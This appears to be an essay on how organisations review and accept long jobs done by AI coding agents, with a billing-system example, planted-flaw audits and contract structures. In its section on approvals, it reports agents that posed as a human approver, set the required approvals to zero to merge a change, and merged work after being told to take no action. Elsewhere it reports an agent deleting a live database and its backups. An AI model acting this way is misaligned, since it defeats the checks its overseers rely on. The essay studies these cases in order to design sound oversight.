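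A professional engineer's seal in the United States demands more involvement. Under the National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics, engineers may not sign plans on subjects in which they lack competence, or plans that others prepared outside their "direction and control". An engineer who set the agent's plan and supervised its work every day might meet that standard. The reviewer in the billing example, who first saw the system when the agent had finished, would not. That reviewer's position is closer to an auditor's, and a suitable statement might be:

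> I reviewed version 1.0 of the billing system for two hours. I read the agent's test report and the refund module. I ran 12 invoices through the system, including two with a refund sent and cleared in the same month. For everything else I relied on the agent's tests, which I did not repeat. The report lists missing purchase-order numbers. I approve release on condition that the contractor restores them within 14 days, and the company reserves its rights until then.

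This deals with flaw A, the missing numbers, and lets a manager see in half a minute that nobody tried any other kind of refund. It doesn't mention refunds that cross a month-end, which trigger flaw B (the double-counted refund). An engineer who thought to list those as untested would probably have tested one. A list of exclusions therefore tends to omit the cases that matter most, so it's safer to list what the reviewer checked and treat everything else as unchecked.

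A reviewer who fears blame may write a statement so narrow that it is worthless, or paste the same cautious paragraph onto every job. The company can limit this by setting minimum checks for each kind of work.

The approval software may also not register the condition. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes two pull requests that an engineer at a London startup approved "with one precondition". GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged with the condition unmet. Manji recommends putting such conditions in a request for changes instead. That doesn't work for a condition that falls due after release, like the 14 days above, so someone has to be responsible for making sure it is met.

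### Ask for evidence that could prove the work wrong

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, suggests listing the claims whose failure would matter and asking what could disprove each one. If an agent changes who can see customer records, the maker can supply tests in which people without permission try to view them. If it moves a database, the maker can rehearse the move and its reversal. A longer explanation from the agent is much less useful. Jarmak cites a review by Fok and Weld, which found that explanations rarely helped people and AI together outperform either alone unless the explanations made the answer easier to verify.

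The billing agent wrote the refund module and its tests, so one mistaken assumption about dates could affect both. Someone else should write the important tests from the company's rules before looking at the code. A second AI agent could do this, though it may make the same mistakes as the first.

Because the billing company has an old system, the contractor could also run last year's transactions through both systems and list every invoice that differs. If the old system was right, both flaws would appear on that list even if nobody thought to check month-ends. The list would also include differences that aren't faults, such as a new invoice layout, and somebody would have to sort through them. This method wouldn't work for a completely new product, which has no old system to compare with.

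Both engineers in Manji's study said their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real data or boundary values. One found a test that had passed in the official run but failed in three of five runs on the engineer's own machine. Two people are too few to prove much, but their accounts fit the experiments in which most reviewers failed because they didn't think of the right test.

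The maker should also hand over records of what the agent did, including which tests it ran, on which version, and whether it changed or deleted any tests. Summaries of these records can be wrong. On 1 October 2026, a script at Manji's company recorded four changes as passing their tests. Three had failed, and the test for the fourth hadn't started. The script had read a general status instead of the result of the required test.

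Nobody will read complete logs that run to thousands of lines. IMDA recommends short approval requests that make the risk clear, and warns that an agent's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. It might be sensible to give reviewers one page of results and exceptions, taken from the testing system rather than the agent's own account, with links to the full records.

The package should also describe the agent's known limits. X0PA, a recruitment software company in an IMDA case study, trains customers to recognise candidates its agents may misjudge, such as people with unusual career paths. A billing vendor could similarly report how often its agent mishandled dates in test projects. Vendors may list every imaginable weakness to protect themselves, so the customer should ask for measured error rates and the most common failures.

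Tomašev and colleagues would build these checks in before the work starts. They propose delegating a task only if someone can verify the result precisely, and splitting it into smaller parts until that is possible. This should help with much of the billing job, but flaw B could remain. One part of the system might record refunds when the company sends them, and another when the bank clears them. Each part would pass its own test while the customer's account still showed $80 instead of $40, so the finished system also needs its own tests.

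### Ask for fewer and larger decisions

Adding approvals can make each one less valuable. In Anthropic's experiment, testers became less likely to block a dangerous command as they answered more prompts.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) expresses the limit on careful review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items that need review in a given period, L is the time each one needs, and C is the total time reviewers have. Suppose four engineers can each spend ten hours a week on reviews, so C is 40 hours. If each job needs two hours, they can review 20 a week. If agents start producing 30 jobs a week, proper review would take 60 hours, so either ten jobs get no review or all 30 get only 80 minutes each.

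Hiring more reviewers may not help for long if the workload keeps growing. Naito calculates that doubling a fixed review capacity postpones overload by only 2.6 years if the workload grows by 30% a year. The model is theoretical and mainly about institutions such as patent offices, which can't control how much people submit. Because a company decides how many agents it runs, it could wait to start a job until a reviewer has time for it.

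It can also stop asking for approvals that don't need human judgment. IMDA recommends reserving approvals for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database unrelated to its task. In the billing job, the agent could write and test code in an isolated copy without asking. The engineer would approve the plan, the transfer of live customer records and the release. The engineer's review of the plan is a good time to add a rule about refunds, since correcting the plan takes almost no work. But each remaining decision covers more work, so a careless approval can do more damage.

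Automated screening can handle much of the rest. Jarmak would use fixed rules for exact violations, such as writing outside an allowed folder, and AI monitors for cases that need context. People would then decide the flagged cases. Jarmak describes an experiment by Kale and colleagues in which sending people only flagged cases improved detection by about 15% over having them oversee everything, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. That experiment was about agents hiding misbehaviour, so its result may not apply to honest mistakes like flaw B.

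Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be a burden. If an agent takes 5,000 harmless actions during a five-day job, the monitor will wrongly flag about 50 of them. The monitor's misses are a more serious problem because nobody sees them. Reviewers should therefore use some of the time they save to check what the monitor can't, such as whether the refund rules match what the company promised its customers.

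Making people think just before they accept the work also helps. Jarmak reports a 199-person experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which this reduced overreliance on AI, while explanations did not. It didn't eliminate overreliance, and participants most disliked the versions that worked best. For the billing system, the approval form could have the engineer name three ways a refund might go wrong before it shows the test results. The engineer might not name month-ends, but this at least targets the step where reviewers most often fail.

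Asking for this on every small change would soon produce meaningless answers. Tomašev and colleagues warn that too many requests cause alarm fatigue, and suggest demanding more effort only when a task is critical or its outcome is uncertain. IMDA similarly suggests written justifications for high-risk actions.

### Plant known flaws

IMDA's May 2026 update recommends auditing human oversight by tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. Very few rejections or very fast responses may mean a reviewer is approving work without looking at it. The update also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'.

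These figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret. If an agent gets 1% of its jobs wrong, there is more than a one-in-three chance that the first 100 contain no errors. A perfect reviewer would then approve all 100, and so would look the same as someone who approves everything.

Planting known flaws gives a more direct estimate of the detection rate. Someone adds a flaw to a copy of the agent's work, a reviewer checks it as an ordinary job, and the company records whether the reviewer finds the flaw. Airports do something similar with software that adds fake images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags.

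If a reviewer finds 8 of 20 planted flaws, the estimated detection rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 61%. If they find 40 of 100, the interval narrows to between 31% and 50%. Few companies could plant 100 flaws for every reviewer of long jobs, so it is more practical to combine a team's results and use individual scores only to identify people who miss nearly everything.

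The same method can suggest how many real flaws remain. Suppose someone plants ten flaws in the billing system, and the engineer finds four of them plus six real ones. If the real flaws were as hard to find as the planted ones, the system had about 15 real flaws (6 ÷ 0.4), and about nine remain.

That condition is hard to meet, because people can plant only flaws they have thought of, and these are often easier to find than the ones reviewers miss. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants usually fixed the ignored refunds but almost never the class-timetable flaw. A company that plants only easy flaws will overestimate how well its reviewers catch subtle ones. The best flaws to plant are probably real ones that earlier reviews missed, so once the company discovers flaw B, it should plant similar flaws in later projects.

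Planting flaws takes reviewers' time, and a missed one could reach customers unless the company blocks the altered copy from release. Reviewers may also pay more attention if they know about the practice. That helps, but the measured rate then holds only while the planting continues. If managers punish people for missing flaws, reviewers will reject sound work to protect themselves, so the company should count wrong rejections too.

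### Check a sample of the agent's work

Utah is using staged checks to find out how well an AI system performs. In October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

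Only the first stage lets the physician stop a wrong prescription before the patient receives it. The later checks can lead to a correction, but they are mainly useful for measuring how often the AI makes mistakes. The table shows the probability that the first 100 or 500 cases include at least one mistake, assuming one decision per patient and a constant error rate.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | At least one in the first 100 | At least one in the first 500 |
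|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | Almost certain |
| 1% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.2% | 18% | 63% |

If the physician finds no mistakes in 100 cases, the true error rate is probably below about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. After 500 cases with no mistakes found, the limit falls to about 0.6%. These limits assume that the physician notices every mistake. If the physician notices only 40% of them, the limits rise to about 7.4% and 1.5%. A sample is therefore weak evidence of the agent's error rate unless someone has also measured how often the reviewer catches mistakes.

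Weekly samples are best at catching sudden, large problems. Suppose the physician checks 20 decisions a week. If an update causes the AI to get 5% of decisions wrong, the first sample has a 64% chance of including a mistake. If the error rate is 1%, the chance is only 18%. Jarmak also points out that a track record describes one configuration. A company that changes the model or its instructions should therefore return to closer checking for a while.

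Utah's approach suits an agent that makes many similar decisions, each small enough to check. A company may commission only one billing system in ten years, so it can't wait until it has commissioned 100. It can sample invoices instead, but a random sample would probably miss flaw B. If 50 of 20,000 monthly invoices are wrong, a random sample of 100 has only a 22% chance of including at least one of them. The company should draw part of the sample from unusual accounts, such as those with refunds, credits or changes of currency.

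### Make sure a person gave the approval

Manji's audit shows how hard it can be to tell whether a person approved anything. Bashi AI, where Manji is the technical lead, makes software that analyses borrowers' financial documents. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of how a company protects its customers' data, and its evidence included a rule that someone other than the author must approve every change to the main code.

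Manji ran many sessions of the coding agent Claude Code through one personal GitHub account. Some sessions wrote code, and another reviewed colleagues' pull requests and submitted approvals. GitHub recorded these approvals exactly as if Manji had typed them.

The study covers 786 pull requests merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji compared GitHub's records with saved transcripts of the agents' sessions. From 3 October the company enforced its rule on the main code without interruption. All 263 changes merged after that date, excluding automatic updates, had been approved from an account other than the author's and had passed the required test. Someone reading only GitHub's records would have concluded that the control worked perfectly.

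But for 71 of those 263 changes (27%), the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. In 57 of the 71, markers in the code showed that an agent had also helped write it. Agents had been involved in both writing and approving these 57 changes, but the record showed one person checking another's work.

Manji had personally decided some of the approvals for those 71 changes and left others to the agent, but kept no record of which were which. People did not necessarily read the other 192 changes closely. One engineer used agents to read code and draft reviews, then checked their findings before posting anything.

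Manji's account could also change the rules. On 29 September an agent ran a script that set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the requirement ten seconds later. Written instructions did little to prevent such actions. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action had merged two pull requests. Of 45 standing corrections that the company later wrote for its agents, 35 had no technical control to enforce them.

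On 14 October, an agent merged seven pull requests in 58 seconds. Six had approvals for an older version, and their tests hadn't started. The company's approval rule didn't cover the branches involved, and the tests later passed. An engineer then approved the combined change before it reached the main code. But the record attributed all seven merges to Manji.

Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, counting approvals only from people on a set list, and letting only people change the approval rules. Manji also recommends that each decision leave a record that an agent can't create. Three days after the study period ended, the agents were still using Manji's account, though Manji planned to change this before the auditor tested the controls. The study can't show how common the problem is elsewhere, because it covers one small startup and Manji ran the agents, chose which incidents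 to record and managed the engineers who answered the survey.

IMDA likewise recommends giving each agent a unique identity linked to a responsible person or department. The log should show whether the agent acted independently or for a particular user, and users shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. These measures would have exposed the 71 approvals, but they wouldn't show whether a person who clicked "approve" had read anything.

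For agents that pass work to other agents, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority. Since an agent can't be liable, the company behind it would have to accept that liability by contract.

Contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit the code under its licence. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* guide prohibits AI agents from adding this line, because only humans can legally make that certification. The person submitting the code must review everything the AI generated and take full responsibility for the contribution. A separate "Assisted-by" line names the AI tool.

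According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the rule arrived with Linux 7.0, and the developer who offered to write it did not commit to enforcing it. An agent using a contributor's account could still add the line. The rule gives the project a person to contact when something breaks, but using it to decide who is responsible for a hidden flaw would be too harsh.

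### Give the reviewer the power to refuse

Jarmak uses four conditions from Sterz and colleagues to judge whether human oversight is real. The reviewer must be able to stop or change the action, see the relevant evidence in time, decide freely, and intend to do the job. Jarmak built an approval queue that seemed to meet the first condition, but an audit found that some scripts kept running when a component was missing, so actions could bypass the reviewer.

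IMDA recommends blocking an action by default if the approval system fails or nobody is available to approve it. The company should test this in an isolated environment by having a reviewer reject a job and checking that nothing goes ahead. It should then repeat the test with parts of the approval system switched off.

Deadlines can undermine even a reviewer who has the technical power to refuse. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. An engineer whose manager has already promised customers a launch date is under similar pressure. The company should set the release date after the review, or at least let the engineer postpone it without asking that manager.

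The reviewer also needs to know the subject. IMDA notes that people who create software by describing it to an AI may lack the expertise to judge the result. Tomašev and colleagues worry that even experts will lose their skills if agents do all the routine work. They suggest occasionally giving people tasks an agent could have done. This is less efficient, but it keeps people able to judge the results.

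One response is to require a senior person's signature. Press reports said Amazon did this for AI-assisted changes after outages on its shopping site in March 2026, but Amazon has denied it. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes internal documents, obtained by CNBC, in which a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported a 90-day programme requiring two reviews and written documentation for changes to 335 critical systems.

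These accounts could both be true, because a rule covering every change to a critical system isn't specific to AI. But Amazon is a poor example of mandatory senior sign-off on AI-assisted code.

Sign-off by a senior engineer also probably wouldn't have prevented the one incident that Amazon linked to an AI tool. The company said an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and that its systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. A senior engineer could have approved the same change without knowing the wiki was out of date. A link to the source page and its date would have given either engineer a better chance of noticing, and tighter limits on what one change could affect would have reduced the damage if neither did.

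## Should acceptance stay provisional for long tasks?

Even a well-designed review will miss some flaws in a long job, so the company could accept the work in two steps. Under provisional acceptance, it would use the billing system and pay most of the price, but the contractor would have to repair defects until final acceptance. This is usually worthwhile for long tasks, provided the provisional period has an end date and the company can still limit the damage when a flaw appears. It helps much less with actions that nobody can undo.

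### Why length matters

Suppose a job has 20 stages, each with an independent 2% chance of a flaw that nobody detects. The chance of at least one hidden flaw is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. With five stages it would be just under 10%, and with 40 it would be 55%. Keeping the risk for a 20-stage job below 10% would require cutting the risk per stage to about 0.5%.

Later stages of a real job build on earlier ones, so the stages are not independent. Suppose the billing agent decides early to store each refund as two entries, one when the company sends it and one when the bank clears it. The invoices, customer statements and tax reports it writes later may then all count refunds twice. When flaws cluster like this, fewer jobs contain any flaw, but the flawed jobs are worse and take longer to repair.

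The reviewer also sees a smaller share of a longer job. If the billing job took 20 days instead of five and the review still took two hours, the engineer would have 15 seconds instead of a minute to review each hour of the agent's work.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks how long a task agents can handle. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon. This is how long skilled people, not the agent, take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate they would grow tenfold in a year, and few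 companies will give their reviewers ten times as long to check the work.

A 50% chance of success is also far below what a company wants from a billing system. If failures came at a steady rate during a task, a model with a 27-hour horizon would have an 80% chance of completing a task of just under nine hours, but a 99% chance only on tasks of about 23 minutes. These figures are a rough guide, since METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes fitting a logistic curve instead.

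Agents seem to do worse on everyday work than on METR's tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of how long a task agents can complete with internal data from Google and from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The benchmark-based estimate for the best models on 1 September was that they could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. Naam calculates that this was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal figures of about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam compared estimates for the same models, the gaps fell to 33 and 41 times.

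The horizons themselves are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time barely changed when the analysis allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, but that a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

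For sign-off, the kind of task matters at least as much as its length. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes steady gains on tasks where a computer can check success, but weaker results on tasks that need judgment. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations they scored to be useful. They could judge those evaluations by reading them, but the company may need several months of invoices to find out whether its billing system is right. Provisional acceptance is most useful for work like the billing system, where success is slow to confirm.

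### How construction contracts separate use from acceptance

Owners of large building projects face a similar problem, because a road or power station can look finished long before anyone knows whether it was built well. Many use the standard contracts of FIDIC, the International Federation of Consulting Engineers. The procedure below is from the 2017 edition of its Red Book, which is meant for projects the owner has designed.

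When the works are complete apart from minor items that don't substantially affect their use, the contractor applies for a taking-over certificate. A contract administrator appointed by the owner has 28 days to issue it or give reasons for refusing. Once it takes effect, the owner can use the works and becomes responsible for looking after them, and the contractor stops owing damages for delay.

The defects notification period then begins and lasts one year unless the contract sets a different length. The contractor must repair the defects that the owner reports, and must pay for the repair if its own workmanship or materials were at fault. If a serious defect keeps the owner from using the works, the owner can have the period extended by up to two years.

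After the period ends and the contractor has made the repairs, the administrator has 28 days to issue a performance certificate. Only this certificate counts as acceptance under the contract, so an owner can let traffic cross a bridge for a year without having accepted it.

Meanwhile the owner holds back part of the price as retention money. The parties choose the amount, but owners commonly deduct 5% or 10% from each interim payment until they hold about 5% of the contract price. They normally release half at taking over and the rest when the defects notification period ends.

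If the billing contract were worth $60,000, a 5% retention would be $3,000, with $1,500 still unpaid after taking over. That is far too little to cover a $100,000 loss. The retention is meant to give the contractor a reason to come back, and if the contractor doesn't, the client can use the money to pay someone else for a small repair.

Some claims survive the performance certificate too. Each side must still meet any obligations it hasn't yet performed, and the law governing the contract usually determines how long the contractor remains liable for latent defects.

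### A version for agent work

FIDIC wrote these contracts for construction, so they don't govern software, but a company and its contractor can copy the structure. The table shows how that might work for the billing system.

| Construction | Billing system |
|---|---|
| Taking over one section at a time | Milestones for the customer records, the refund rules and a trial run beside the old system |
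| Taking-over certificate | Approval for live use, stating what the reviewer checked and which defects remain |
| Defects notification period | A fixed number of days that includes several billing cycles |
| Retention money | A share of the fee that the contractor receives later |
| Performance certificate | Final acceptance, after the contractor has repaired the reported defects |

Milestones help because a reviewer can correct an early mistake before the agent builds on it. If extra checks at each milestone caught 40% of the flaws that would otherwise go undetected, the 2% risk per stage would fall to 1.2%, and the risk across all 20 stages would fall from 33% to 21%. Passing a milestone should let the agent continue, but shouldn't count as final acceptance of that part, because the parts may still fail when they run together.

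The contract must also say that sending live invoices isn't final acceptance, because sales law may otherwise treat use as acceptance. Approval for live use can still limit which defects the company may raise later. It makes sense to give the company a short time, perhaps 14 days, to object to defects that the test report lists or a reasonable review would reveal, and to keep the longer period for hidden ones. The company would then have to raise flaw A, the missing purchase-order number, early, but could report flaw B, the double-counted refund, when it appeared.

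Tomašev and colleagues propose something similar for markets in which agents hire other agents. Before starting a task, an agent would put money into escrow, where a neutral party or a program would hold it. The customer could challenge the work within a fixed period by putting up a matching sum. If the two sides couldn't resolve the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents would decide who gets the money. An error found after the deadline would lower the agent's reputation score but would not trigger a payment.

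Unlike ordinary retention, escrow protects the contractor's money if the customer goes bankrupt. The matching sum discourages frivolous challenges, but it could also stop a small customer from making a valid one. Because the proposal counts silence as success, it has the same weakness as other deemed-acceptance clauses. A fair compromise would be to release the holdback automatically if the customer reports nothing, while preserving the customer's legal claims for latent defects.

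A company that runs the agent itself has no contractor's fee to hold back, and a vendor that charges a monthly subscription is unlikely to guarantee every job. In *Agentic AI contracts*, the Australian law firm Lander & Rogers expects vendors to refuse blanket liability but perhaps to accept liability for specific duties, such as regularly monitoring and testing the agent or keeping more up-to-date backups. The company could ask for these duties to last at least as long as its own provisional period. Internally, it can also keep the old system available and reserve some of the engineers' time for repairs until a set date.

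The agent itself may need provisional acceptance too, because a vendor can change it after the customer has tested it. Lander & Rogers recommend that customers accept an agent only if it refuses certain high-risk commands, such as deleting data without human approval. They also suggest requiring the vendor to give notice and get consent before adding new capabilities, and to reverse any change the customer didn't approve.

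### Choosing the period: an illustration

A longer provisional period catches more flaws but costs more to keep open. The figures in the following calculation are invented, except for the 6.6% chance that an approved job is flawed, which comes from the earlier example of a reviewer who misses most silent defects.

Suppose flaws take 60 days to surface on average, and a flaw that hasn't surfaced yet is equally likely to do so on any given day. The time until a flaw surfaces then follows an exponential distribution, so the chance that it surfaces within T days is 1 − e^(−T/60). This is 39% for 30 days, 78% for 90 days and 95% for 180 days.

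Suppose also that it saves $100,000 if the flaw surfaces while the contractor is still bound to repair it, and that keeping acceptance open costs $20 a day. That might cover the delayed payment, the stored records and the staff who must remain available. The expected net benefit of a period of T days is:

0.066 × $100,000 × (1 − e^(−T/60)) − $20 × T

The best period ends when the benefit of one more day falls to its cost, $20. That benefit is the derivative of the first part, ($6,600 ÷ 60) × e^(−T/60), or $110 × e^(−T/60). It starts at $110 and falls as fewer undiscovered flaws remain. Setting it equal to $20 gives e^(−T/60) = 20/110, so T = 60 × ln(5.5), or about 102 days.

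| Period | Chance that an existing flaw surfaces | Expected saving | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 39% | $2,600 | $600 | $2,000 |
| 90 days | 78% | $5,130 | $1,800 | $3,330 |
| 102 days | 82% | $5,390 | $2,040 | $3,350 |
| 180 days | 95% | $6,270 | $3,600 | $2,670 |
| 365 days | 99.8% | $6,580 | $7,300 | −$720 |

The company doesn't need to find the exact optimum, because 90 days is only about $30 worse than 102. But copying the one-year period from construction would cost more than it saved.

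The $100,000 is a real saving only if the contractor's duty reduces the total loss. If flaw B costs $100,000 whoever pays for it, making the contractor pay just moves the loss from one party to the other. The duty would reduce the total if, for example, a contractor with the logs at hand can stop the overcharging sooner and correct the accounts more cheaply. Making the contractor pay may also encourage it to produce fewer flaws, but that belongs in the calculation as a lower flaw rate.

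The best period depends heavily on how much of the loss the repair duty avoids rather than shifts to the contractor. If it avoids only $30,000 and shifts the other $70,000, the best period falls to about 30 days. If it avoids less than about $18,000, even the first day costs more than it is worth. The company might still want a longer period to protect itself, but it should expect the contractor to charge for the extra risk.

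Better review also shortens the best period for keeping acceptance provisional. With the reviewer who catches 90% of flaws, only about 1.2% of approved jobs are flawed, so keeping acceptance open is no longer worth $20 a day.

Flaws that take much longer to surface don't necessarily justify a much longer provisional period. If flaws took an average of 180 days to surface instead of 60, the best period would be about 109 days, and more than half of the flaws would surface after it ended. If they took an average of a year, the best period would be zero, because too few flaws would surface each day to justify the cost of keeping acceptance provisional. It would then be cheaper to close the job, release the holdback and leave the company with an ordinary claim for latent defects.

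The exponential assumption also fits a billing system poorly, because billing flaws tend to appear at particular times, such as month-end. A period of 102 days always includes at least three month-ends, and it would have included the discovery of flaw B on day 100, but only just. It would be safer to end the period after a particular event, such as the company reconciling its third set of month-end invoices with its bank records. A fixed final date would still protect the contractor if the company kept delaying the reconciliation.

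### The case against leaving acceptance open

A contractor needs to know when it has earned its money, because until then it must keep records, remain available for repairs and allow for possible claims. Agents make this harder by increasing the number of jobs a firm can deliver. If acceptance stays provisional for 102 days, a firm that delivers 50 jobs a year has about 14 of them open at any time. If agents let it deliver 1,000 a month, it has more than 3,300 open. A large vendor can treat this as a predictable expense, but a small one may run short of cash.

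The provisional period should therefore depend on the job. A marketing page that the customer can check in ten minutes doesn't need one. Where a period is justified, the holdback can be small and the contract can cap the cost of repairs, so even before final acceptance the contractor knows the most it can lose.

A second objection is that customers will review less carefully if they know they can complain later. If this lowered the reviewer's detection rate from 39.4% to 20%, the share of approved jobs that are flawed would rise from 6.6% to 8.6% in the earlier example with 1,000 jobs. The short deadline for visible defects should limit this, because a customer who doesn't look would lose its contractual right to have them repaired for free. Customers also have a reason of their own to be careful, since a repair doesn't win back people who left after receiving a wrong invoice.

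Later edits are harder to handle because the contractor can reasonably object to repairing other people's mistakes. The contract could limit the contractor's duty to flaws that also appear in a preserved copy of the accepted version. If the company rewrites a module entirely, the contractor's duty for that module could end early. Some disputes would remain, for example over a flaw that was harmless until a later change exposed it.

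The model behind the agent may also be unavailable by the time a flaw appears. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, so the best available model may well change during a 102-day period, and a vendor may withdraw the old one. Nobody could then rerun the job with the original model to see what went wrong. The contractor should therefore promise a working result rather than a repair by the same agent, and keep the logs and test results until final acceptance.

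The company also has a reason to delay final acceptance because models improve. Shortly before accepting, it could give a newer model its refund rules and have the model search the original work for defects. This might reveal some that would otherwise have surfaced years later.

### What it takes to undo acceptance

The law may allow a company to revoke acceptance of seriously defective goods, but that helps only if the company can return to a working system. Restoring the old billing code takes an afternoon, but handling the data is harder. The old code contains no record of the past 100 days, and a copy of the customer accounts from day 0 leaves out every payment since then.

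The company can avoid this problem by storing the original record of each charge, payment and refund separately from the calculated balances. It can then run all 100 days of records through the corrected code and compare the results with what customers paid. If it has stored only the balances, it may be unable to tell which ones include a double-counted refund.

The company also needs to record what each output depends on. The wrong balance may have gone into an invoice, a tax report, a reminder about an unpaid bill and a decision to suspend an account. Correcting the refund module doesn't correct any of these. If the company records which version of the system produced each output and which data it used, it can find the affected customers in hours. Otherwise, it may have to check every account.

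In April 2026 the founder of PocketOS, which supplies software to rental businesses, said publicly that an AI coding agent had deleted the company's live database and all its volume-level backups, which are copies of a whole storage disk. According to Lander & Rogers, PocketOS had to restore a three-month-old backup and work with its clients to rebuild the missing data from sources such as emails and calendar records.

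An agent should not have permission to delete the backups of the system it is changing. The company should also rehearse the rollback before the system goes live, using a copy of the data that includes transactions made after the change. A rehearsal can reveal, for example, that the old system can't read a new kind of account. If the company repeats the rehearsal after each major edit, it will also know when it can no longer practically roll back and must repair the new system instead.

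### Actions that nobody can undo

Some harm remains however good the records are. The company can ask the bank or recipient to return a mistaken payment, but the recipient may have spent it. If the agent emails one customer's invoices to another, the company can ask the recipient to delete them, but can't make that person forget what they read. Provisional acceptance can't reverse either event, though it may still help the company recover money from the contractor.

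Irreversible actions need checks beforehand, and Tomašev and colleagues would require explicit confirmation before an agent takes one. If an irreversible and highly critical part of a job fails, they would stop the agent immediately or pass the problem to a person. If the delegator can reverse the failed part, automatically reassigning the work to another agent may be enough.

A company can also make some actions reversible for a while. It can hold outgoing payments until the next morning, delay emails for an hour, and archive deleted records for 30 days before erasing them. The reviewer can then look at what the agent is about to do instead of approving a general plan. For the billing system, the company could send the first invoices to a small group that includes customers with recent refunds, and wait for the payments and any complaints before sending the rest. None of this works for actions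 that must happen at once, such as trades in a fast-moving market, so the company needs strict limits on how much the agent can spend on them.

These delays don't have to last as long as the provisional period. A payment may need one careful check before it is sent, while the code that calculated it may need several months of use to test it. If almost every action in a job is irreversible, the company should put most of its effort into checking beforehand, because most of the harm would already be done by the time a flaw appeared during the provisional period.

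### Work that a computer can check

For some work, a computer can check correctness completely. A formal proof sets out a mathematical argument in enough detail for a program called a proof checker to verify every step. The same technique can prove that software has a stated property for every possible input. Tomašev and colleagues give mathematical proofs and formal code verification as examples of work that people can delegate without trusting whoever does it.

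Length matters much less for machine-checked proofs. A reviewer may be unable to follow a proof with 100,000 steps, but the checker examines all of them, so the risk doesn't build up as it does in ordinary work. Once the checker has passed the proof, the company can accept it as final without waiting to see whether an error surfaces in use. The company should run the checker itself, on the accepted version, and confirm that the proof has no gaps and doesn't depend on unapproved assumptions. The checker could have a defect, but using a second, independent checker makes it much less likely that a defect would go unnoticed.

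But the checker can't verify that the agent proved the right statement. The contractor could supply a valid proof that the refund total on every account equals the sum of the refund entries, even for a system with flaw B, if the system makes two entries for the same refund. A proof that the system counts every refund once if it is sent and cleared in the same month would also be valid, and equally useless for finding flaw B. The company needs a proof that the system subtracts each refund exactly once from what the customer has paid, regardless of when the refund is sent and cleared.

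Even that statement may leave something out. It might assume that every refund has a unique reference number, when the company's bank occasionally reuses a number. The proof may also describe a simplified model of the refund module rather than the code that runs. Acceptance of the statement, its assumptions and its connection to the live system should therefore stay provisional, even if acceptance of the proof is final.

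The same limit applies to the cryptographic proofs that Tomašev and colleagues discuss. These proofs can show that a particular program ran correctly on particular data without revealing the data. If the program counts refunds twice, the proof will still correctly show that it produced $80.

Formal proof still makes the reviewer's job much easier. An engineer with two hours can't closely read five days' worth of code, but can probably read a page of statements about refunds, compare them with the company's rules and ask a colleague in accounts what is missing. But much of a billing system, such as the wording of an invoice or which customers to remind first, has no precise statement to prove. For those parts, the company needs ordinary review and a period of use before final acceptance.
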